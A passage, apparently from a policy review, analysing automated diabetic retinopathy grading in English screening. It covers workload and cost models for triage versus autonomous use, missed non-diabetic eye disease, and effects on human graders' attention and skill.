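Software that misses disease at one visit may miss it again at the next, because a program that has not changed will treat similar photographs in a similar way. North East London has 40 human graders, so a different person will often read the patient's next set and may notice what the last one overlooked. If one program replaced those graders, it would grade every patient's photographs at every visit. It could still get a different result the next time, because new photographs will differ in focus and lighting, and an update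 may change how it grades them.

Disease should become easier to detect as it worsens. All eight systems detected R2 more reliably than R1M1, so a patient who progressed from R1M1 to R2 would probably receive a positive result at the next visit. The next visit is less of a safeguard for patients with active proliferative disease, who need urgent referral now, or for those whose maculopathy damages central vision while its signs stay just as faint.

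The North East London data contain about 75,000 more encounters than people, so many patients appear more than once. Rudnicka and colleagues analysed each encounter separately. Linking each patient's visits would show how many patients with referable disease each system cleared twice in a row, and whether the acuity rule would have caught them. A programme should have that figure before it lets software-cleared patients wait two years.

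## False alarms, grading workload and cost

The two systems that missed the fewest cases of referable disease in North East London also raised many false alarms. EyeArt flagged about a quarter of people without retinopathy, and NEC flagged three in five. The cost of a false alarm depends on who deals with the patient next.

If the software mistakenly flags a patient with healthy eyes under triage, a grader checks the photographs, finds nothing after a few minutes and returns the patient to routine screening. The patient receives the same letter as they would have without the software. Under autonomous grading, the same mistake leads to a referral. The patient has to travel to an eye clinic, probably have drops that blur their sight for some hours, and wait for a specialist to tell them that nothing is wrong. The visit also takes up an appointment that someone with disease could have used.

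Patients with background retinopathy (R1) increase the difference. Triage software correctly flags them, but under autonomous grading they also count as false referrals.

### Ten thousand people under triage

If 10,000 screening visits had the same case mix as the North East London comparison, about 6,540 would be by people without retinopathy, 1,970 by people with background changes alone, and 1,215 by people with referable disease. Another 280 would produce ungradable photographs.

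Today a primary grader reads all 10,000 sets, and secondary graders read about 4,100 of them (the abnormal sets and 10% of the normal ones). If EyeArt replaced the primary grader, it would flag 48.5% of visits, or 4,850. Secondary graders would read those and 10% of the sets it cleared, about 5,400 in all. The table repeats the calculation for NEC, which flags 73.5% of visits, and MONA, which flags 22.8%. It also covers each system used as a filter. Gradings are rounded to the nearest hundred.

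| Arrangement | Primary gradings | Secondary gradings | Total | Referable cases the software clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grading today | 10,000 | 4,100 | 14,100 | Not applicable |
| EyeArt as primary grader | 0 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 22 |
| NEC as primary grader | 0 | 7,600 | 7,600 | 16 |
| MONA as primary grader | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 192 |
| EyeArt as filter | 4,800 | 3,800 | 8,700 | 22 |
| NEC as filter | 7,300 | 4,000 | 11,300 | 16 |
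| MONA as filter | 2,300 | 2,800 | 5,100 | 192 |

Total grading falls in every arrangement. When software replaces the primary grader, it falls by 62% with EyeArt, 46% with NEC and 78% with MONA. But secondary grading rises by about 30% with EyeArt and 85% with NEC, because no human primary grader dismisses the false alarms first. Used as filters, the same systems save less grading overall but slightly reduce the secondary graders' work.

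MONA flags about 2,570 fewer people than EyeArt, but much of this saving comes from missing retinopathy. Around 1,440 of these people have healthy eyes, which is a real gain. The rest are roughly 800 people with background changes, 170 with referable disease and 170 with photographs human graders found ungradable. A programme that compared systems on workload alone would count all of these as savings.

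The rise in secondary grading matters more if a secondary reading costs more than a primary one. Rudnicka and colleagues say the grading levels reflect experience and expertise, but the statistician who responded to the 2021 consultation disputed that secondary graders were more experienced. If a secondary reading costs twice as much, using EyeArt as the primary grader saves the equivalent of 7,500 primary readings per 10,000 visits, while using NEC saves 3,000. NEC would save nothing if a secondary reading cost about three times as much as a primary one.

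These figures rest on several simplifications:

- They treat the final grade as what the primary grader saw, and they send ungradable sets to the secondary grader, whereas the NHS chart sends them straight to the referral outcome grader.
- They leave out arbitration and the referral outcome grader's work.
- They count every reading as equal, although a grader may need longer to dismiss a false alarm than to pass an obviously normal set.
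- They assume that the software's result does not sway the secondary grader (anchoring).
- The North East London data include surveillance clinics, so an ordinary screening clinic would see less disease and the software would flag fewer people.

Safeguards also add work. If staff also sent everyone with visual acuity of 6/12 or worse to a grader, secondary gradings would rise to about 5,900 with EyeArt and 4,200 with MONA. With EyeArt, checking each additional tenth of the cleared sets would add 515 readings. If graders read every cleared set, as a cautious evaluation might require at first, the total would be 10,000.

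Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that software could reduce human grading by 26% to 77%, and give a figure of up to 80% in their conclusion. They count visits that would need no human grading, apart from quality-control checks, whereas the table counts readings. The 77% figure is for MONA. Among the three systems that matched human graders on all referable disease, the reduction by their measure ranges from 26% for NEC to 52% for EyeArt, and a programme should plan around that range.

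### The same people under autonomous grading

If EyeArt graded the 10,000 people on its own at its triage threshold, it would refer about 4,850 of them. Only about one in four of those would have referable disease. Nearly 3,400 would have healthy eyes or background changes, in almost equal numbers, and the rest would have ungradable photographs.

That is an unfair test of autonomous grading, because the manufacturer set this threshold to catch any retinopathy. Rudnicka and colleagues report higher thresholds in their appendix, which allow a fairer test, although MONA and Remidio don't have them. The table applies the published rates to the same 10,000 people. It leaves out those with ungradable photographs, who need another examination in any case.

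| System and threshold | Referable cases missed | False referrals | Share of those referred who have referable disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt, triage threshold | 22 | 3,390 | 26% |
| EyeArt, higher threshold | 60 | 2,070 | 36% |
| NEC, triage threshold | 16 | 5,910 | 17% |
| NEC, higher threshold | 63 | 3,800 | 23% |
| OphtAI, triage threshold | 124 | 2,170 | 33% |
| OphtAI, higher threshold | 232 | 1,540 | 39% |
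| Remidio, only threshold | 158 | 1,620 | 39% |
| MONA, only threshold | 192 | 1,150 | 47% |

Raising EyeArt's threshold reduces its sensitivity from 98.2% to 95.1%. The higher threshold avoids about 1,320 false referrals but misses 38 more people with referable disease, which is about 35 false referrals avoided for each additional person missed. Nearly all of the 38 have R1M1, about two have R2, and fewer than one has proliferative disease. The higher threshold is the better choice for a service that has decided on autonomous grading.

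EyeArt would still refer about 3,490 of 10,000 people, including those whose photographs are ungradable. Human graders currently pass about 1,500 of the same 10,000 to the referral outcome grader, who sends many of them to a surveillance clinic instead of a hospital. Without that grader, a hospital could receive all 3,490.

Some systems miss too much disease at their higher threshold to use it for referral, whatever the manufacturer intends. At that threshold, EyeCheckup AI flags only 24% of referable disease and 65% of proliferative disease, and DRISTi flags 36% and 87%. No service could let either system issue results without human graders at that setting.

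England's quality standard for human graders requires a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease and a specificity above 80% to limit needless hospital referrals. Remidio is the only system that meets both requirements at its triage threshold, with 87.0% sensitivity and 80.9% specificity, but it misses 158 people. None of the six higher thresholds meets both. EyeArt comes closest to combining the sensitivity of the actual primary graders (94.6%) with an acceptable specificity, but its specificity of 75.7% is still too low. On these data, no system was ready to replace the whole English pathway at either setting.

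In its American pivotal trial, EyeArt's specificity for more-than-mild retinopathy was 88%. At that specificity, about 1,000 of the 10,000 would be falsely referred, half as many as in the table. The two results need not conflict. As Rudnicka and colleagues map the grades, England's R1 includes level 35 on the research scale, where the American more-than-mild category begins, so some of the false referrals in the table would have counted as correct in the American trial. A service with fewer patients who have background changes alone would also see fewer false referrals. In North East London, such patients made one visit in five, and EyeArt flagged nearly half of them even at its higher threshold.

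False referrals would also fall unevenly on patients. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt's higher threshold flags 43.2% of those aged 75 or over and 13.4% of those aged 30 to 44. It flags 32.7% of Black patients and 21.7% of White patients. NEC does worst with the young, flagging 71.2% of people under 30 who have no referable disease, compared with 40.1% of those aged 45 to 59. These figures include photographs that the software could not assess, and cataracts and small pupils probably explain part of the excess in older people. Graders would deal with these false alarms under triage, but autonomous grading would send more patients from the heavily flagged groups on unnecessary trips, which may be hardest for the oldest.

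The higher threshold could also help triage. With EyeArt as primary grader, it would cut secondary gradings from 5,400 to about 4,100, the same as today, while still removing all 10,000 primary gradings. However, EyeArt would miss the same 38 additional cases and clear just over half of the people with background changes, who might then wait two years for their next photographs. Because a false alarm has such minor consequences here, the triage threshold is still preferable unless secondary graders are the bottleneck.

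### The Singapore cost comparison

The best-known cost comparison of these workflows is Xie and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (2020), which modelled the cost of screening 39,006 consecutive patients seen by Singapore's national programme in 2015. The paper compared human grading with two uses of deep learning, the technique behind most current automated graders. In the semi-automated model, software triaged the photographs before a secondary human assessment, while in the fully automated model no person assessed them.

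| Workflow | Cost per patient per year (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Triage | 62 |
| Full automation | 66 |
| Human grading | 77 |

Most of the saving comes from using software. Full automation costs $11 less than human grading, and having graders check the flagged patients saves another $4. The consultations this check prevents must therefore cost more than the graders' time.

Xie and colleagues estimate that triage would save $489,000 a year, roughly 20% of the programme's screening costs. Saving $15 per patient on 39,006 patients would come to $585,000, so they presumably assumed fewer patients a year. Their forecast saving of $15 million a year by 2050 equals $15 for each of the million people they expect to have diabetes in Singapore. They therefore seem to assume that everyone with diabetes will attend screening every year and that relative prices will not change.

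The study is a *cost-minimisation analysis*, a method for finding the cheapest option when health results are treated as equivalent. It used sensitivity as an input, but its outcome was total cost. In such a model, missing a patient can appear to save money because nobody pays for a consultation, unless the model includes the later cost of treatment or lost sight. The result is good evidence that false referrals can cost more than the grading that prevents them. It provides little evidence about which workflow is better for patients, and the study's prices and software are now more than five years old.

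### What would make full automation cheaper

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose triage and full automation use the same software at the same threshold, and one person reads each flagged set. Triage is then cheaper when:

cost of one reading ÷ cost of one clinic visit < share of flagged patients whose referral the reader cancels

At its higher threshold, EyeArt flags about 3,490 of the 10,000, including ungradable sets, and 2,070 of these are false referrals. A reader who recognised 80% of the false referrals would cancel about 1,650, or 47% of all those flagged. Triage would therefore be cheaper than full replacement unless a reading cost nearly half as much as a visit. That is very unlikely in a country with trained graders, because a reading takes minutes, while a visit takes up a specialist, a clinic and much of the patient's day.

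Four changes could reverse the order:

- *Scarce graders.* If a clinic has to pay a specialist to read photographs, or recruit and train someone for a few sets a week, each reading becomes expensive.
- *Cheap visits.* An optometrist in the same building might examine a flagged patient for little more than the cost of a remote reading.
- *Fewer false alarms.* If a reading costs 5% of a visit, full automation is cheaper only when fewer than one flagged patient in 20 is a false alarm. With the North East London case mix, that would take a specificity of about 99%, far above anything in the table.
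- *More disease.* In a clinic where most patients have referable retinopathy, a reader has few referrals to cancel.

The Singapore result is easier to overturn than the English example because the two uses of software differ in cost by only $4. If a consultation cost $100, four fewer false referrals per 100 people screened under full replacement would remove most or all of triage's cost advantage. If the software flagged a quarter of patients, a $16 increase in the cost of each human reading would have the same effect.

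Cost formulas also leave out the disease that a single reader can wrongly dismiss. If the reader recognised 95% of referable cases, the check would cancel about 58 necessary referrals along with the 1,650 needless ones, or one for every 28. A health service that considered one lost referral worse than 28 needless visits would have reason to drop the check, even though it saves money. Most of those 58 people would have R1M1, for which a year's delay is usually less dangerous than for proliferative disease. Sending disagreements to a further grader would restore some of their referrals but require more readings. Immediate results may bring more patients to treatment, a benefit that a study pricing only readings and visits would also miss.

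### British estimates and the evidence since 2025

The main British savings estimate is also old. Rudnicka and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by members of their team that triage could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year, or £4 to £5 for each person screened, if about two million people had annual screening. It was based on older software that performed less well, so current systems might save more.

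Two-year screening, by contrast, reduces the share of visits that software can clear, because it leaves fewer normal photographs. If two-year screening removed half of the visits by people without retinopathy from the 10,000, EyeArt would clear 41% of the remaining visits instead of 52%.

The newer studies give better accuracy figures but no new prices. Rudnicka and colleagues argued in 2025 that triage could be cost-effective even with a low specificity, but they did not measure costs. They called for new analyses that compare current practice with triage by different systems, and annual screening with screening every two years. In March 2026, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no such British study to rely on. The choice of system matters in these analyses because NEC as primary grader leaves 40% more secondary readings than EyeArt.

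The price of the software is the other large unknown. On the figures above, using EyeArt as the primary grader saves nearly nine human readings for every ten people screened. A fee per patient above the cost of nine-tenths of a reading would therefore cancel the saving, even before the costs of installation and monitoring. Using EyeArt as a filter, the safer role, saves about five and a half readings for every ten people, so the break-even fee would be only about three-fifths as high.

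## Eye disease that is not diabetic

Triage saves work because nobody reads most of the photographs that the software clears. Some of those photographs show eye disease unrelated to diabetes. A human grader who notices it can report it, but software built to find retinopathy has no way to do so.

### What graders notice

*Evaluation of the prevalence of non-diabetic eye disease detected at first screen* (Ramachandran, Schmiedel and colleagues, 2021) reports how common such findings were among 22,771 people first screened in Auckland, New Zealand, between 2008 and 2018. Graders there fill in a form that lists other eye diseases alongside retinopathy. The table shows the main findings and the share of people who had each.

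| Finding | What it is | What it calls for | All ages | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet macular degeneration | New vessels leaking beneath the macula | Urgent treatment | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| Drusen | Deposits under the retina, sometimes an early sign of macular degeneration | Advice on smoking and diet | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | A blocked vein, with bleeding in the area it drains | Prompt specialist assessment | 1.3% | 2.2% |
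| Arterial embolus | A fragment lodged in a retinal artery | Prompt check of heart and stroke risk | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Suspicious optic disc | A nerve head whose shape suggests glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve | Further tests, rarely urgent | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Choroidal naevus | A pigmented spot beneath the retina, like a mole | Usually nothing; urgent referral if it might be a melanoma | 2.4% | 4.5% |
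| Hypertensive retinopathy | Vessel changes due to high blood pressure | A blood pressure check | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| Cataract | A cloudy lens | Surgery if it spoils the patient's sight | 13.7% | 37.1% |

In all, 45% of people had at least one finding, but few were urgent. The most important urgent finding is wet macular degeneration, which can destroy central vision unless treated quickly. The 16.2% rate of macular degeneration in people over 75 probably includes many who already had a diagnosis. Ramachandran and colleagues excluded known glaucoma from their count of suspicious discs, but they describe no such step for macular degeneration.

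Some findings matter more for a patient's general health than for their eyes. For example, graders saw hypertensive changes in 976 people who had not been diagnosed with high blood pressure.

### How often a finding leads to referral

The number of referrals is a better guide to what patients would lose than the amount of all visible disease. Pandey, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Irish National Diabetic RetinaScreen Programme*, followed 120,048 people through five rounds of screening between 2013 and 2018. Irish graders referred selected non-diabetic conditions to treatment centres and used an urgent route for suspected wet macular degeneration.

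Referrals for other eye disease rose from 393 per 100,000 people screened in the first round to 3,225 in the fifth, while referable retinopathy fell from 13,229 to 4,237 per 100,000 as the programme worked through the backlog of undetected disease. By the fifth round, other eye disease accounted for 43% of all referrals. It also led to 370 urgent referrals, compared with 752 for retinopathy.

The eightfold rise in other eye disease within six years probably happened because graders began to report more of what they saw. A real increase of that size is not credible, and most of the rise took place by the third round. The amount of disease a programme finds depends heavily on what it asks graders to look for.

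Triage would not put all these referrals at risk. In the last three rounds, about 19% of referred patients had a slit lamp examination first, mostly because their photographs were ungradable or they could not sit for the camera. Most of these patients had non-urgent conditions unrelated to diabetes. By a rough calculation from these shares, slit lamp examiners found nearly half of the non-urgent non-diabetic disease but only a tenth of the suspected wet macular degeneration. Graders found the rest in photographs, which led to about 170 referrals per 10,000 people screened, 26 of them urgent.

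Other studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things:

- *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* describes remote screening at American clinics for people with poor access to care. Readers recorded other findings in 1,213 of 10,540 adequate examinations (11.5%), most often suspected macular degeneration. The published counts add up only if none of those 1,213 had diabetic eye disease, so about one in seven people whom a perfect filter would clear had something else.
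- *Datasheet for the IDHea Primary Care Screening Dataset*, a 2025 preprint, covers more than 360,000 eyes photographed in American primary care. Its counts imply drusen or pigment changes in about 3% of readable eyes and suspected glaucoma in just over 1%.
- *Estimated Prevalence of Other Ocular Disease Fundus Photography Findings*, a conference-style abstract, uses a US national health survey from 2005–2008. Among 757 people with diabetes and no more than mild retinopathy, 44.5% had at least one of 12 other conditions.

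The 44.5% figure is less alarming given that 36.3% of the 4,053 people without diabetes in the same survey also had one of the 12 conditions. Most of what a grader might notice is therefore the ordinary eye disease of middle and old age, and the 44.5% includes findings that need no treatment.

*Ocular biomarkers*, a study that ran retinopathy software on photographs of adults with high blood pressure, gives the rate of *referable* incidental disease in human diabetic screening as 24% to 45%. This range is also easy to misread, because the upper figure matches the Auckland count of people with any finding, including drusen and naevi. The Irish rate of about 3% is much closer to the proportion a programme would refer.

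### Whether such disease is the programme's business

Macdonald and colleagues give the official British position that finding other eye disease is outside the screening programme's scope, because the programme exists to detect diabetic eye disease and tells patients that they still need routine eye checks. They add that automated graders missed no serious macular conditions in earlier evaluations.

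That reassurance comes from the 2016 assessment by Tufail's team, which tested older software. It applies only to the macula, not to optic discs or to vein occlusions elsewhere in the retina. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review included four studies of automated grading in live services, but none of them counted other eye disease.

The argument about scope is stronger. Deliberately looking for a disease requires evidence that the test is accurate and that earlier detection helps, and a photograph taken to show retinopathy may be a poor test for something else. Glaucoma is the clearest example, because diagnosing it requires eye pressure measurements and a visual field test. Ramachandran and colleagues note that only a minority of people with suspicious discs in similar programmes had glaucoma, and conclude that referring people for suspicious discs is not justified. But they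 recommend that programmes screen for wet macular degeneration and for its intermediate stage, which patients often don't notice. Whether screening should cover other eye diseases may therefore depend on the disease.

England's documents are less firm than Macdonald and colleagues. Guidance from PHE Screening, updated in September 2024, says incidental findings are outside the programme's scope but lets services refer patients directly to hospital if they have a written procedure and inform the GP. *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways* tells services to write such a procedure. *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements*, updated in April 2025, lists "screen negative but other eye pathology is present" as one of the four results that can end a screening visit.

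Services must check that patients with referable retinopathy reach hospital, but PHE Screening says that they need not do so for patients with other eye disease. The programme passes on what graders happen to see without promising to look for it. This is reasonable while people read all the photographs, because noticing a vein occlusion takes them almost no extra effort. Software would take away a service that patients now receive, even if nobody promised it to them, and calling that service out of scope does not show how much they would lose.

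Graders also need to recognise other diseases to grade retinopathy correctly. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme warns in its definitions that a cluster of haemorrhages may be a vein occlusion rather than R2. The small detour vessels that form after an occlusion can also resemble the abnormal vessels that count towards R2. A referral outcome grader must consider other causes of poor sight, such as macular degeneration, before blaming diabetes.

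### Who has another eye examination

The screening programme officially leaves eye disease other than retinopathy to optometrists, which works only if patients have routine sight tests. The College of Optometrists' *Examining patients with diabetes mellitus* advises optometrists to recall people who are in an NHS diabetic eye screening programme at the same interval as people without diabetes. It adds that optometrists need not widen the pupils just to look for retinopathy where such a programme exists, which leaves that task to the programme.

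Patients who attend screening but skip sight tests could lose their only check for non-diabetic eye disease if software replaced human graders. Patients might easily skip sight tests because a screening appointment, with its eye drops, eye chart and photographs, feels like a full eye examination. Neither the College nor Macdonald and colleagues say how many patients do this, so it is unclear how often software would remove a patient's only check rather than a duplicate. The NHS could find out by linking the screening register to records of sight tests.

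The problem is probably worse where the case for autonomous grading is strongest. Many patients there do not see an eye specialist, so few are likely to have anyone else checking them for glaucoma. A patient may take a negative result for retinopathy to mean that both eyes are healthy.

### Two patients in each workflow

The table shows what would happen to two hypothetical patients under each design. The first has a fresh vein occlusion that has filled one quarter of the retina with haemorrhages. The second has no retinopathy and reads the chart well, but one optic disc has the hollowed shape that suggests glaucoma. We assume that the software is designed to detect only retinopathy and that the second patient is not in a quality-control sample.

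| Workflow | Vein occlusion | Suspicious disc |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading today | Graders see it and refer the patient | The primary grader may notice it |
| Filter role | Software probably flags it, and graders see it as they do today | Software probably clears it, and no one looks |
| Primary-grader role | Software probably flags it, and the secondary grader sees it | Software probably clears it, and no one looks |
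| Human check of positives | Software probably flags it, and the reviewer sees it | Software probably clears it, and no one looks |
| Second reader | A person sees it whatever the software finds | The human reader may notice it |
| Autonomous grading | The patient probably gets a referral for retinopathy | Software probably clears it, and no one looks |

The first patient does fairly well in every row because haemorrhages are also a sign of retinopathy. But even after the case reaches a person, a grader who mistakes the bleeding for R2L would send the patient to a surveillance clinic instead of hospital. If a reviewer checks the software's positives, they might cancel the referral because there is no retinopathy, so the programme must allow referrals for other eye disease.

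Under autonomous grading, the software mislabels the vein occlusion but still refers the patient to a specialist. The wrong label does little harm if the appointment is soon, but it could seriously harm someone with wet macular degeneration if the clinic books them as a routine case.

The second patient needs a person to look at the photographs and notice the optic disc. But the loss from removing human graders is smaller than it appears from the table, because many primary graders would not have noticed the disc, and most people with such discs do not have glaucoma.

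### When software flags other disease by accident

Retinopathy software detects visual patterns that some other diseases share. Wet macular degeneration can produce haemorrhages and exudates near the centre of the macula, so the software may well flag it as diabetic disease. It may miss a naevus or a hollowed optic disc, which look nothing like retinopathy, or an embolus, which is a single small spot in an artery.

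*Ocular biomarkers* suggests that the software's false positives among people with diabetes may include much of the useful incidental disease that human graders find. Its reason is that the software's findings in adults with high blood pressure were similar in kind and frequency to those reported from human diabetic screening, apart from a skew towards hypertensive changes. This makes accidental detection plausible, but it does not show what share of non-diabetic eye disease the software flags, because measuring that requires someone to examine the photographs it cleared as well.

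A grader may also see other disease because the software has flagged the patient for an unrelated reason. If the patient with the suspicious disc also had one microaneurysm, triage software would probably send the photographs to a grader. False alarms have the same effect, and their rate varies widely. EyeArt flags 26% of people without retinopathy, NEC 61% and MONA 4%, so graders would see photographs from far more patients without retinopathy with NEC than with MONA.

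In the Irish figures, graders referred 170 patients per 10,000 for other disease. If none of these patients had retinopathy, software flagged them no more often than anyone else without retinopathy, and graders still checked 10% of the cleared sets, then about 110 of the 170 would go unseen by graders with EyeArt, 60 with NEC and 145 with MONA. The real numbers should be smaller, since some of these patients also have retinopathy and some have diseases that resemble it. Urgent cases are the most likely to be flagged because of that resemblance. Still, the calculation shows that making retinopathy software more specific saves graders' time but leaves more patients with other eye diseases unseen.

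### Software that looks for several diseases

The obvious remedy is to train software to find the other diseases too. Brightics RA, the Korean program in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, has separate detectors for retinopathy, macular degeneration, vein occlusion, suspected glaucoma and epiretinal membrane (a thin film on the retina's surface). Four doctors from specialties other than ophthalmology read 500 photographs without the software, then read them again with it at least six weeks later.

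The study scored the doctors on each disease with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if they find most cases and most of their positive calls are right. Their average rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for suspected glaucoma, from 0.56 to 0.81 for vein occlusion and from 0.46 to 0.70 for macular degeneration. These large gains suggest that a program can help non-specialists with the diseases that retinopathy software does not cover.

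These results only weakly support letting such a program clear patients. The researchers chose the photographs by disease, so the set contained far more disease than a screening clinic would see. On normal photographs, the software alone had an F1 score of 0.15, and doctors using it scored 0.47. The paper describes the doctors' score as the lower one, which contradicts its numbers. It also reports a modest increase in false positive referrals and says that rarer diseases would remain hard to detect because the training data contained few examples of them.

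Each additional detector adds false alarms. If each of five detectors clears 95% of people who do not have its disease, and their errors are independent, then 23% of people with none of the five diseases will trigger at least one. If each clears 99%, the share falls to 5%. Detectors for rare diseases are the hardest to justify. If arterial emboli were as common as in Auckland, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 18 of about 20 cases in 10,000 people and raise roughly 500 false alarms.

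Correctly detecting other eye diseases also adds work. *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care* reports a US pilot in which photographs of 200 consecutive patients were checked for a wide range of conditions. Eighty patients (40%) had disease that met the threshold for referral, but only seven had referable diabetic retinopathy. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, a Spanish study of 301 people, family doctors referred 34.5% after reading their photographs but suspected retinopathy in only 13.6%.

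Few eye services could absorb referrals at the US pilot's rate. A million screening visits would lead to 400,000 referrals of all kinds, compared with about 75,000 at the Irish programme's fifth-round rate. Pandey and colleagues report that a chronic shortage of capacity already frustrated patients and ophthalmologists in Ireland, where non-diabetic referrals were only about 3% of visits. The Irish programme's clinical director said at a 2025 conference that it was streamlining its separate pathway for patients with non-diabetic eye disease and looking to deploy AI, according to Medical Independent's *Diabetic RetinaScreen demand continuing to grow*.

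A programme would do better to add one or two diseases than to buy the software that detects the most. Wet macular degeneration is the best candidate because it is urgent, treatable and fairly common in older patients. Retinal vein occlusion could be added next. The programme should not add suspicious optic discs until it can offer further tests before referral. Under triage, graders could dismiss the extra false alarms only if they had learned to recognise the added disease.

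### Eyesight, samples and letters

Programmes could also use a simpler measure, the acuity rule, which sends anyone with poor sight to a grader. It should also bring in many people with cataract or wet macular degeneration. Staff in England record acuity in both eyes, and the rule should apply to each eye separately, because a healthy eye can hide sight loss in the other. But it would miss the patient with the suspicious disc, since glaucoma usually spares central vision until late. It would also miss most people with drusen, naevi or emboli, because they read the chart normally.

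Graders who read the random sample would catch little of the other eye disease among cleared patients, but if they recorded every finding they would normally refer, the programme could estimate how much the software misses. England's proposed in-service evaluation could collect this information from the start, especially if people read all the cleared image sets at first.

Clearer letters would cost least. English services already use template letters for results, so one change in wording would reach every patient. The letter to patients cleared by the software could explain that the software checked only for diabetic retinopathy and that nobody looked for glaucoma or macular degeneration, then ask them to book a sight test. Patients may not act on this, as many do not attend follow-up even after a positive result. A programme could find out by randomly assigning patients to one of two versions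 of the letter and counting their sight tests over the following year or two.

Staff could also ask patients at the appointment when they last had a sight test. If it was several years ago, a person could read the photographs whatever the software found. Human graders would then check the patients who have no other eye examination, though the amount of extra grading would depend on how many of them there are.

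## Graders' attention and skill

Most plans for automated grading keep some human graders and assume they will still read photographs as well as they do now. But software changes the mix of photographs graders see, which may affect how they judge each one. Experienced graders may also lose skills they no longer use, and new graders may never acquire them. A change in attention could reverse as soon as the old mix of photographs returned, but lost skills would take much longer to restore.

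### Why people miss what is rare

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when one appeared 50% of the time, 16% when one appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time.

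One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which is like raising software's operating threshold. They would then miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms, even though they can tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working clinic whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12%. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

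The clinic and the laboratory differed in the share of cancers, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were taking part in a study. Not every experiment shows the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports none, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

### How triage changes the mix

A filter removes mostly healthy patients, so disease becomes more common among the photographs that graders read. Secondary graders currently receive photographs that a person has already selected. If software replaces the primary grader, disease can become less common among the photographs they receive. The table applies the North East London figures to both roles and includes the 10% sample of normal or cleared sets that secondary graders read.

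| Who is reading | Sets with referable disease | Sets with no retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Primary grader today | 12% | 65% |
| Primary grader, EyeArt as filter | 25% | 36% |
| Secondary grader today | 29% | 16% |
| Secondary grader, EyeArt as filter | 31% | 17% |
| Secondary grader, EyeArt as primary grader | 22% | 41% |
| Secondary grader, NEC as primary grader | 16% | 56% |

If the prevalence effect applies to retinal photographs, a filter should help primary graders find disease. The 2024 English proposal would make disease less common among the sets that secondary graders read, so these graders might miss slightly more of it.

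Both changes are small compared with those in the experiments. Breast cancer appears in about 0.3% of screening mammograms, whereas about 35% of visits in North East London involved some retinopathy. Graders who see disease this often are unlikely to miss it at rates close to those Evans and colleagues found.

Only about 0.4% of the people EyeArt clears have referable disease, so a grader who read the sample of cleared patients as a separate batch would find almost nothing for hours. Programmes should mix the sample into the ordinary queue, where graders expect to see disease.

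### What graders call abnormal

Seeing more disease may also make graders more willing to report it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who originally screened the same women.

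| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half the women have cancer, no software | 81% | 67% |
| Half the women have cancer, software's result shown | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists found more cancers but recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to flag weaker signs. They expect triage to have a similar effect. Showing the radiologists results from software set up for ordinary screening partly reversed the change in their judgments.

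Retinal triage should cause a much smaller shift. A filter roughly doubles the share of referable disease, whereas this experiment raised the share of cancer more than a hundredfold. The comparison was also imperfect, because different radiologists did the original screening, with access to information about earlier biopsies and symptoms.

Even a small shift could affect hospitals, though. EyeArt flags about 3,390 people without referable disease among every 10,000 screened. If graders referred an extra 1% of these people, they would make 34 more referrals, or about 3,400 in a programme that screens a million people a year. Arbitration would stop some of these referrals, and surveillance clinics would take others.

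No experiment appears to have tested the prevalence effect on retinal photographs. If the effect occurs there, *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* shows that it would be most likely to change decisions about moderate disease. In that study, 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists separated referable from non-referable retinopathy correctly 86.3% of the time. They did worst on moderate disease, where only 37.5% of answers matched the reference grade. Moderate disease is close to the line for referral, so a small change in how readily graders call it abnormal could alter whether the patient is referred.

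Macdonald and colleagues say a live trial should look for changes such as altered attention to patients flagged by software. A screening programme could measure this by inserting photographs with known grades into the ordinary queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, before and after it introduces the software. It would have to keep the invented patients' results out of the real records.

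Inserting known positive cases is less promising as a way to reduce the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known positives did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

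### Whether people lose skill when they use software

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

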